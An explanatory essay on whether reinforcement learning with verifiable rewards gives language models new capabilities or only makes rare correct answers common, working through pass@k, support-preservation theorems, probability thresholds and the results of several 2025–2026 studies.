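# When Making a Rare Solution Reliable Counts as a New Capability

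## The dispute, and the quantities it turns on

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it attempt a task, scoring each attempt, and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of language models use it to improve their models at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about what the models gain from it. Suppose a model is given a hard programming problem, and a set of tests checks whether its program is correct. Before training, about one attempt in a million passes the tests. After training, nine in ten do. Some researchers would call this a new capability, because a model that succeeds once in a million attempts cannot do the task in any ordinary sense. Others would call it a reweighting, because the model could already produce a passing program and training made such programs common.

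The dispute took its current form in April 2025, when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) reported that models trained with reinforcement learning solve more problems than their base models when each gets one attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets hundreds.

### From a model to a success probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To produce an answer, software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

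P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Before any cut-off for unlikely tokens, the model assigns every possible sequence of tokens a probability greater than zero.

A verifier is a procedure that decides whether an answer is correct, such as an answer key, a set of unit tests or a proof checker. The success probability p is the chance that one attempt passes the verifier. It equals the sum of P(y | x) over all passing answers. In the running example, many programs would pass the tests, and their probabilities under the untrained model add up to 0.000001.

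The value of p also depends on how people run the model. Changing the prompt changes every factor in the product above. Temperature divides the model's token scores before they become probabilities, so a low temperature favors the most likely tokens and a high one gives less likely tokens a better chance. Yue and colleagues found that one untrained model did worse at temperatures above 1.0, where its text lost coherence, while the trained version's performance stayed fairly steady.

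The limit on answer length also matters, because a verifier usually counts an unfinished answer as a failure. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) ran a small trained model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, and its untrained counterpart on the same 1,000 problems. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the untrained model hit the limit in 30.6 percent of its attempts and the trained one in 12.2 percent. At 32,000 tokens, the figures fell to 5.6 and 0.4 percent. So part of the trained model's lead under the short limit came from finishing more of its answers.

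The base model here is the model before the training being studied. It is usually a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, but some studies start from a model already trained further on instructions or worked solutions.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each training problem, and a verifier scores each answer 1 or 0. GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. The model learns from its own attempts, without being given a correct solution.

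### Repeated attempts

A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one passes is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Let E be the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success. There is always a first attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and the expected number of further attempts is then E again. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

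| Success probability p | Expected attempts, 1/p | pass@10 | pass@256 | pass@1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.999 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.096 | 0.92 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00026 | 0.63 |

Even a million attempts at odds of one in a million leave a 37 percent chance of no success at all.

On a single problem, the model with the higher p has the higher pass@k at every k, so the two curves never cross. Crossings appear only when researchers average pass@k over many problems. In Yang's example, a base model solved each of two problems from a 2024 mathematics competition in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. If those two problems were the whole benchmark and the observed rates were exact, training would have raised average pass@1 from 0.11 to 0.41. The base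 model would still be ahead from k = 6 onward, because it would eventually solve both problems and the trained model only one. A crossing is thus evidence that training made some problems harder for the model. It doesn't show what happened on the problems where the model improved, such as the running example.

### What Yue and colleagues measured

The group, based at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, revised the paper several times during 2025. It compared RLVR models with the models they were trained from. It used RLVR models released by other developers for the main comparisons in mathematics and programming, and trained one itself for reasoning about images.

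| Field | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters; Qwen2.5-Math-7B; LLaMA-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Reasoning about images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

In most tests, each model answered at temperature 0.6 with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without the worked examples that researchers often give base models to guide their output. In mathematics, each model made 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AMC23 and AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems. To estimate pass@k from n attempts, c of them correct, the group computed the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include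 at least one correct one: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew, in mathematics, programming and image tasks. Yue and colleagues report that the crossings occur when k is in "the tens or hundreds" and otherwise show them only in plots. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

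Yang re-ran four of the same model pairs on a different pool of 1,000 problems, with an 8,000-token limit, and reported exactly where each pair's curves crossed. The crossings came at k = 25 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 34 for both the 14- and 32-billion ones, and 74 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Only the crossing at 25 passed Yang's test for an early gain followed by a real later loss, and only narrowly, before any correction for the number of comparisons. The other three could be sampling noise, or they could be real, since 1,000 problems are too few to confirm a shallow crossing reliably. For another model in the same study, with twice as many attempts per problem, Yang estimated a 14 percent chance of confirming one.

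The paper by Yue and colleagues also contains results that do not fit the general pattern. In a controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms. On MATH500 at k = 256, the base model solved 96.2 percent of problems, and all six trained models solved slightly more, between 96.4 and 97.4 percent. Longer training with GRPO removed the advantage, and pass@256 on MATH500 fell to 95.4 percent after 450 steps. Over the same run, pass@1 on the training problems, which came from the harder Omni-MATH collection, rose from 9.9 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3 percent.

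Comparing which problems each model solved is more relevant to the running example. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME24 problem, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30, including all 19 that its trained counterpart solved. On MATH500, with 128 attempts per problem, 1.0 percent of the problems were solved only by the trained model and 3.6 percent only by the base model. If training had produced a jump as large as the invented one, from a base success probability of one in a million, the problem would almost certainly have counted as solved only by the trained model, because the base model would have had about a 0.1 percent chance of even one success in 1,024 attempts. The AIME24 comparison therefore contained no jumps that large, and the MATH500 comparison contained few, if any.

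A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, so the group read the models' written reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME24, the group first removed problems that a model could get right by guessing. The base model then had sound reasoning for five of six problems, with one ambiguous case set aside, and the trained model for four of six. In the image tasks, both models had sound reasoning for seven of eight. The samples are small, but they are evidence that the base models' late successes were not mostly luck.

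The group's other argument uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, averaged per token. They collected 16 answers from each model to each of two AIME24 problems. The base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability per token as the more likely of its own answers. Two problems are limited evidence for a general claim, and a single rare step can have little effect on a per-token average. If a 1,000-token answer depends on one token with a probability of one in a million, its perplexity is only about 1.4 percent higher than if that token were certain.

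Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base models' output distribution, and that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. They contrast this with distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions. The distilled model they tested outscored its base model across the whole pass@k curve. On their project page, they say that larger models and more training data might change the outcome, and that they do not claim reinforcement learning can never go further.

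### Amplification and creation

The amplification reading is that RLVR makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give, and that the ability behind those answers comes from pretraining. On their project page, Yue and colleagues distinguish this from random typing, which would also produce any correct answer eventually, by the size of the probability. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and an answer of 200 tokens, random typing would produce a particular text about once in 10^895 attempts, whereas the base models solved most of the test problems within 128 or 1,024. Apparent counterexamples have also failed with more sampling. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained with RLVR, reported four AIME24 problems that it solved and its base model did not, with 64 attempts each. Yue and colleagues kept sampling the base model, which solved three of the four within 1,024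 attempts and the last after 5,120.

The training procedure gives a reason to expect this. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that RLVR typically draws 8 or 16 answers per problem. Training therefore registers success only on problems that the model already solves at least once in that many tries. The model was nearly certain to solve those problems at large k before the update, so improving on them adds essentially nothing to pass@k there. Yang's own controlled runs fit the prediction. Four models trained with GRPO from one base model all fell behind it near k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. A defender of amplification can grant that the gains are large and useful. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference, Yue and colleagues credited RLVR's practical value mainly to better sampling efficiency. Their standard for real discovery was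 move 37 by AlphaGo, a strategy the Go-playing program found on its own, and they saw no equivalent yet in open-source RLVR.

On the creation reading, having a capability means being able to exercise it when the task comes up, so a model that passes once in a million attempts does not have it. Nothing in the base model's output distinguishes the one passing program from the 999,999 failures. The verifier supplied that information, and after training the model succeeds without a verifier. The reply about random typing also supports this side. If one chance in 10^895 is too small to count as an ability, then having a capability depends on how large the probability is, and a defender of creation can hold that one in a million is also too small. Few people would say that a Go program picking legal moves at random had the strategy behind AlphaGo's 37th move, even though it would have had some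 chance of playing that move.

Defenders of creation can also question how general the crossing is. Yang notes that some researchers attribute it to the choice of metric or to training runs that were too short. Yang's cleanest test used 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell below their base model, at k = 22 and k = 25, with statistical support. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss at any k up to 128, and one of them, the same AceReason-Nemotron, had a higher measured pass@k than its base model throughout that range.

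## New as outside the set of outputs a model can sample

One way to make the dispute precise is to ask whether training lets a model produce anything that it had no chance of producing before. For a given prompt x, the strict support of a model is the set of outputs to which it gives any probability above zero:

supp(P) = { y : P(y | x) > 0 }

In this sense, a capability is new if the trained model's strict support, the set of outputs to which it gives nonzero probability, includes a passing output that the base model's does not. Yue and colleagues used similar language in their conclusion about the base models' output distribution.

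### Why training never adds to strict support

The function that turns a model's token scores into probabilities is called softmax. If z_v is the score of token v, its probability is

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a positive probability. A finite answer's probability, as a product of such numbers, is positive too. If all scores lie between −M and M and the vocabulary has V tokens, an answer of T tokens has a probability of at least (exp(−2M)/V)^T.

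Every softmax model with a given vocabulary therefore has the same strict support, which is the set of all finite sequences that the software permits. Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning can add to it. A network with random weights and roughly equal scores for 30,000 tokens would write any particular 1,000-token proof about once in 10^4,477 attempts, so in this sense it "can" write every proof of that length, including proofs that nobody has found. This weakens any argument from strict support that a model's abilities come from pretraining, because pretraining also only reweights what a random network could produce. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call strict support "too weak for capability analysis" for this reason.

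A program that guesses encryption keys is a simpler test. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and the program flips a fair coin for each. Each guess has a 2^−128 chance of being right, or about 3 × 10^−39. Anyone can verify a guess by trying to decrypt a message with it. Every key is in the program's strict support, but nobody would say that the program can break the encryption, because at a trillion guesses per second it would need about 10^19 years on average to find the right key.

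Suppose a program guesses a 128-bit key at random, and then someone gives it the correct key, so it succeeds every time. If a new capability must be an output that previously had zero probability, the program has gained none, because it could already have guessed the key. The set of keys it can output has shrunk from every possible key to one. Reinforcement learning could not have produced this improvement in practice, because even a billion guesses would have only a 3 × 10^−30 chance of including a success to reinforce.

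### Systems that do have zeros

A defender of strict support can reply that real systems rule out some outputs completely. Software often truncates the distribution before it draws a token, which gives the discarded tokens a probability of exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 95 percent. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability.

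Which tokens have zero probability depends on the sampling settings. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026), a paper on a training method meant to encourage exploration, used a min-p fraction of 0.01 throughout, but trained at temperature 1 and tested at 0.3. If the software applies temperature before the cut-off, a token needs at least 1 percent of the leading token's probability to survive during training, and about 25 percent, measured at temperature 1, to survive during testing. The same weights would then have two different strict supports.

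Truncation can also remove one success and keep another that is equally rare. Suppose a passing program depends on 20 choices, and at each one the model splits its probability evenly between the right token and a wrong one. The model's chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million, but every token it needs survives the usual cut-offs. If the program depended instead on one token with a probability of one in a million, truncation would remove that token. Training that made both programs reliable would count as creating a new capability only for the second. Under min-p sampling with a 1 percent cut-off, a capability could count as new because one token rose from 0.9 to 1.1 percent of the leading token's probability.

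A mask gives a token zero probability by setting its score to minus infinity, for instance to force a model to write in a format that other software can read. A mask that blocks the letter "e" doesn't remove the model's ability to spell, and the model can write the letter again once the mask is removed.

Context limits, which cap how many tokens a model can handle at once, are harder to remove. A 40,000-token proof has probability zero for any model limited to 32,768 tokens. But the limit excludes that proof for an expert model and a random network alike, and RLVR normally doesn't change the limit.

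Computers also store numbers with finite precision, so very small probabilities round to zero. In the standard 32-bit format, this happens when a token's score is more than about 104 below the leading token's. In the 16-bit format called half precision, a gap of about 17 is enough. Random number generators also limit the possible outputs, because most compute their numbers from a starting value called a seed, and a 64-bit seed has only 2^64 possible values. If the key-guessing program takes a fresh seed for each guess, it can produce at most 2^64 of the 2^128 keys, so nearly every key has a true probability of zero. A better generator would make the missing keys possible without making the program any better at breaking encryption.

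Such zeros can matter to someone who has to use a system under fixed settings, but they are poor evidence about what the model has learned, because people can create or remove most of them without changing any weights.

### How reward changes the odds

Training can change a model's behavior completely without crossing a zero. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Let P₀ be the base model's distribution over answers to one prompt, π the trained model's, and R(y) the reward for answer y. The objective is to maximize

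J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π ‖ P₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π ‖ P₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/P₀(y)), measures how far π departs from P₀. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best π, define

π*(y) = P₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/P₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

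J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore the base distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(R(y)/β) and then rescaled.

With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, all passing answers gain by the same factor. If the base model's success probability is p, the optimum's is

p* = p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β))

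and dividing by 1 − p* gives a simple rule for the odds:

p* / (1 − p*) = exp(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

In the running example, p rises from 0.000001 to 0.9, so the odds rise from about one in a million to 9, a factor of 9 million. The natural logarithm of that factor is about 16, so a penalty coefficient of about 0.062 is enough to produce this increase. Each passing program becomes 900,000 times more likely, and the relative frequencies of the passing programs stay the same.

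| 1/β | β | Odds multiplier | p* from 10^−6 | p* from 2^−128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 148 | 0.00015 | 4 × 10^−37 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.022 | 6 × 10^−35 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 8.9 million | 0.90 | 3 × 10^−32 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 485 million | 0.998 | 1 × 10^−30 |
| 91 | 0.011 | 3 × 10^39 | above 0.9999 | 0.91 |

Even the key-guessing program reaches 0.91 if the penalty is weak enough. But the formula describes the best possible distribution, and a training run that never samples the key cannot find that distribution.

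Li and Liu use the same formula to separate eliciting a capability from creating one. They argue that the reweighting account fails as the base probability approaches zero, because the required adjustment becomes infinite. A softmax model never reaches that limit, since it gives every output a nonzero probability. For the 128-bit key, the natural logarithm of the required increase is only about 89. In practice, their distinction depends on what a model can produce within a limited budget.

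### What the support-preservation theorems prove

Several papers prove that training on a model's own samples cannot enlarge its support. An earlier version of *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for strict support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability. The proof starts with the trained model identical to the base model. If an answer has probability zero, the model never samples it, so the answer contributes nothing to the update and its probability stays at zero. Therefore, the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's as k grows without limit.

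A softmax model has no zero probabilities for the theorem to preserve, and both limits equal 1 whenever some permitted answer is correct. Wu and colleagues note that exact zeros rarely occur in practice. Truncation would create some, but the proof then has another problem, because all answers depend on the same weights. An update based on one answer also changes the probabilities of answers that the model did not sample, and it can push a token above the cut-off. Models improve on unfamiliar problems through this spillover. When Lee and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems, its average pass@1 on three separate benchmarks rose from 0.227 to 0.266.

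The *SAGE* paper restates the theorem with a small positive threshold ε in place of zero. In this version, every correct answer whose probability is above ε after training already had a probability above ε before training. Lee and colleagues infer that conventional RLVR is "fundamentally incapable" of bringing new answers above the threshold. They assume that ε is too small to detect in the training samples and that sampling and updates follow standard procedures.

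These assumptions are not enough to prove the theorem. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their experiments. Suppose that only one program passes the tests and that its base probability is one in a million. With that β, the optimum they derive in the same paper would raise the probability to 0.998. If ε is 0.0001, training would move the program from below the threshold to far above it, which the theorem rules out.

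To avoid the contradiction, the theorem needs two further assumptions. Training must never sample a correct answer whose probability is below the threshold, and updates from other answers must never raise such an answer above it. The first is easy to satisfy for a single problem. Lee and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt, and eight attempts would miss a one-in-a-million success 99.9992 percent of the time. The second fails whenever learning carries over between problems. The theorem is therefore best read as a claim about training runs that never find the rare answer and learn nothing useful from the others.

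The paper's worked example avoids the difficulty in another way. It has two correct answers, one with a probability of one in a million. Both earn the same reward, so ordinary training leaves the rare one's probability unchanged. This shows how a rare correct method can stay rare beside a common correct one. In the running example, by contrast, nearly all the competing programs fail.

Lee and colleagues credit the theorem to Wu and colleagues, whose earlier, weaker version gives an upper limit on how likely a rare answer can become after an update. If the update includes no separate source of exploration, the limit is at least exp(1/β) × ε. With β at 0.05 and ε at 0.0001, that is more than 48,000. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the limit rules nothing out at these settings.

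The threshold is also difficult to apply to individual texts. Wu and colleagues measured the average uncertainty per token and the average answer length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Multiplying the two suggests that a typical answer had a probability of roughly 10^−2,000. With ε at 0.0001, almost no full-length answer would meet the threshold, before or after training, even on problems that the model solves reliably.

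The revised version of *The Invisible Leash* applies the threshold to p, the total probability of all correct answers to a problem. This reverses the theorem's direction, because the optimum multiplies the odds of success by a number greater than 1. Every problem above the threshold stays above it, and others can rise above it. For the same reason, the optimum does not lower pass@k for any k. The losses that some studies have measured at large k must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, such as limited sampling or interference between problems that share weights.

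In one of the revised paper's tests, which resembles the running example, the models had to color a 20-vertex graph so that connected vertices had different colors. The base model's pass@1 was 0.000 to three decimal places, and the trained model's was 0.881. With 4,096 attempts per puzzle, the base model reached 0.901. It could already solve most of these puzzles given enough attempts, but a single attempt at each would have produced almost only failures.

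### A boundary defined by unlimited attempts

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to models that use tools. Its metric, pass@(k,T), allows each of the k runs at most T rounds of tool use. It defines a model's capability boundary at depth T as the set of questions for which pass@(k,T) has a limit above zero as k grows without bound. Training expands the boundary if the trained model's set contains a question that the base model could not answer with any number of attempts.

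The limit is 1 if a single run has any chance of success and 0 otherwise, so the definition only tests whether that chance is above zero. A softmax model sampled without truncation always has some chance of success, provided that a correct answer fits within the length limit, because it can write that answer as a guess without using a tool. Every such model therefore has the same boundary at every depth, and no training can expand it.

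Zhai and colleagues argue that some questions require several rounds of tool use. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to look up the film before it knows whom to search for next, and they say no amount of resampling with a single search can compensate. But a model may remember the director or guess the nationality. On 100 two-step questions like this, with 64 attempts each, their base model solved 3 without searching, 67 with one search and 77 with up to five. Extra searches made success more likely on questions where the model already had some chance. In an extreme case, where the answer is a 128-bit key stored in a searchable document, one search could raise the chance of success from 2^−128 to nearly 1, but the model could output the key even without searching.

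The experiments use a finite version of the definition, counting a question as inside the boundary if at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. The revised *Invisible Leash* gives the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success probability, after n failures and no successes, as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 4.6 percent after 64 failures and about 0.04 percent after 8,192. It never reaches zero, so failures alone cannot show that a question is outside the boundary as defined.

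Zhai and colleagues report that reinforcement learning expanded the boundary, and they attribute the gain to reweighting strategies the base model already had. Those two claims conflict under their formal definition, because reweighting cannot make a zero probability positive.

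## New as rising above a stated probability threshold

Under a more practical definition, a capability is new if training raises a task's success probability p from below a stated nonzero threshold to above it. By this standard, a program that guesses keys at random doesn't count as able to break encryption. But researchers have to choose the threshold, and they have chosen very different ones, so the same result can count as a new capability in one paper and an old one in another.

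### Where researchers draw the line

In the revised *Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues define the accessible-question set at resolution ε as the questions whose success probability exceeds ε:

A_ε = { x : p(x) > ε }

The paper does not set a value for the threshold ε. Since nobody can observe p directly, its counts use observed support, the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in n attempts. A question's chance of entering this set is its pass@n, which is about 63 percent when p equals 1/n, so a question near the boundary can be in the set on one run and out of it on the next.

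Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use two thresholds for p, the model's chance of solving a task in one attempt. A task is in the null set if p is below about 0.023, in the feasible set if p is at least 0.125, and transitional if p is in between. A model gains a capability when a task moves from the null set to the feasible set, as 22.6 percent of null-set tasks did in the group's experiment with synthetic algebra problems. The 0.125 threshold assumes a budget of eight attempts, which would yield one success on average. A task at that threshold has only a 66 percent chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts, so the model does not necessarily solve feasible tasks reliably.

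Li and Liu set no number. Their accessible support is the set of behaviors that a model can practically produce within limits on sampling, search and training. They distinguish four regimes:

- Demonstration-covered elicitation: the model already produces the behavior regularly, and training stabilizes it. Following a required format is a typical case.
- Tail reweighting: the behavior is rare in single attempts but appears with repeated sampling, and training makes it common.
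- Barrier-crossing discovery: success depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling rarely completes. Search, tools or feedback on partial work can help the model get through.
- Unsupported: the model gives the behavior no probability, so training needs new information.

Li and Liu call demonstration-covered elicitation and tail reweighting "capability elicitation". They reserve "capability creation" for changes in what the model can reach, as in barrier-crossing discovery.

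Probability alone cannot distinguish a tail from a barrier. The model writes each of the two rare programs described earlier about once in a million attempts, but one depends on 20 choices with even odds and the other on a single unlikely token. If a checker tests each choice as the model makes it, the first program takes about two tries per choice, or 40 in all. Checking each step barely reduces the number of tries for the second. Whether a behavior is accessible therefore depends on the kind of search available as well as the number of attempts.

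### The rule of three

The threshold of 0.023 comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. After n failures and no successes, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If all 128 attempts at a problem fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success probability p is about 0.023. To show with the same confidence that p is below one in a million, a researcher would need about three million failures in a row.

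The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. Wang and colleagues describe success on a null-set task as effectively a zero-probability event, but a task with p = 0.01 has a 28 percent chance of producing no success in 128 attempts, and its expected number of successes in a thousand attempts is ten. Their test also differs from their definition. A task with p = 0.02 belongs in the null set as defined, but it has a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. They tracked progress only on tasks with no observed success, so a single success would exclude it.

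Smaller samples are much less informative. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* warns against treating eight failures during training as proof that a problem is unsolved. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, eight attempts all fail 66 percent of the time, while 256 attempts almost certainly include a success.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found this kind of error when comparing 20 trained models with their starting models, all of which could already reason at length. Yang counted a problem as unsolved if a model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. At 95 percent confidence, eight failures only show that p, the chance of success on each attempt, is below 0.31. On 144 physics problems, only the trained model succeeded, but just 3.5 percent of these apparent gains held up when Yang resampled the problems or read the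 solutions.

Even before that check, such problems accounted for little of the improvement. Yang totaled the trained models' scores on problems that the starting models left unsolved, then subtracted the starting models' scores on problems that the trained models left unsolved. The difference was at most 2.1 percentage points of pass@1 on any of four physics and mathematics sets. The main physics set left less room for such gains because it included only problems that a related model could sometimes solve.

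### One result, two verdicts

Suppose training raises a task's success probability from 0.001 to 0.9. Wang and colleagues would count this as a new capability, because the task moves from the null set to the feasible set. Li and Liu would call the same change elicitation if the budget allows a few thousand attempts, because the base model would already produce some successes. Under observed support, the classification therefore depends on the sample size.

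| Definition | From 0.001 to 0.9 | From 0.000001 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible-question set, ε = 0.01 | New | New |
| Accessible-question set, ε = 0.0001 | Not new | New |
| Observed support, 256 attempts | New in 77% of experiments | New in over 99.9% |
| Observed support, 8,192 attempts | New in 0.03% of experiments | New in 99.2% |
| From null set to feasible set | New | New |
| Accessible support, budget of a few thousand attempts | Elicitation | Creation, if search cannot shorten the task |

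Wu and colleagues use 256 attempts in some comparisons and 8,192 in others. They would usually count the rise from a probability of 0.001 as new with 256 attempts but not with 8,192.

The null-set test and observed support can give very different results on their 20-vertex graph-coloring puzzles. The base model solved 90 percent of the puzzles within 4,096 attempts but only 25 percent within 128. If the measured rates are accurate, it would usually have no success in 128 attempts on about 75 percent of them. The trained model averaged 88 percent on single attempts, so at least 86 percent of the puzzles would be feasible after training. The null-set test would then count a new capability on at least 60 percent of the puzzles, while observed support with 4,096 attempts would count one on at most 10 percent.

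### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues compared each of eight trained models with its starting model, using the same questions and number of attempts for both. They sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The mathematics questions came from six benchmarks, and the other questions covered facts, science, logic, language and programming.

The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters made 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 2,048 at each of the others. The models with 14 billion parameters made 4,096 attempts at each mathematics question and 1,024 at each of the others. OLMo-2, with 1 billion parameters, attempted only mathematics questions, 256 times each. The vision-language model OVR-7B made 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question with images.

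| Trained model | Both solved | Only trained solved | Only base solved | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
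| OVR-7B | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every trained model lost more questions than it gained. Some turnover is due to chance, because a rare success can appear in one sample and not in another. But if training had made no difference, gains and losses should be about equal. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 questions and lost 175, a split so uneven that it would almost never happen by chance. The differences for Phi4, OLMo-2 and OVR-7B are small enough that they could be due to chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as OLMo-2's would occur about one time in seven.

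The ratio of 175 losses to 48 gains can also be misleading, because the base model solved far more questions than it failed. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 6.8 percent of the 2,563 questions the base model solved and gained 5.7 percent of the 841 it failed. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, where the base model had left more questions unsolved.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether further training inevitably causes these losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and separately with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions. On the Minerva benchmark, the DAPO model was ahead with one attempt, at 40.8 percent against 36.0. With 256 attempts, it solved 55.2 percent, compared with 63.2 for the base model and 66.9 for the fine-tuned model. DAPO reduced the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on four of the six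 mathematics benchmarks, and fine-tuning reduced it on none.

In another DAPO run, the losses grew with training. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 questions on an olympiad benchmark and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

### The re-test of ProRL

The ProRL models were trained for an unusually long time on mathematics, programming, puzzles and other tasks. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues reported that the base model failed many tasks no matter how many times it was sampled, while the trained model passed them every time. One way to test that claim is to give the base model more attempts.

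Wu and colleagues did this for 15 sets of puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection with automatic checkers. The counts above exclude these puzzles. At the largest budgets, ProRL and the base model were level on nine sets, and each led on three. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in eight of the sets.

| Puzzle set | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest budget | Base, largest budget | ProRL, largest budget |
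|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0 | 18 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph coloring, hard | 12 | 96 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph coloring, 20 vertices | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
| Boxnet | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
| ARC 1D | 1 | 4 | 2,048 | 57 | 68 |
| Leg counting | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |
| Family relationships | 14 | 84 | 1,024 | 100 | 88 |
| Power function | 47 | 62 | 1,024 | 100 | 90 |

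At the largest budget, the base model solved at least a third of the puzzles in each of the 15 sets, so it did not fail completely on any of them. Wu and colleagues say they focused on tasks that the *ProRL* paper had highlighted as hard for the base model, but they do not mark which of the 15 sets those were. The dice puzzles and the 20-vertex graphs fit the earlier claim best, because they are the only sets where the base model scored zero on a single attempt. With thousands of attempts, it solved most or all of the puzzles in both sets.

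Results on Boxnet, a planning task, are better evidence of a lasting gain. The gap between the base model and ProRL did not shrink when Wu and colleagues doubled the budget from 8,192 to 16,384 attempts. The base model's score rose from 33.2 to 34.5 percent, and ProRL's rose from 47.5 to 49.2 percent.

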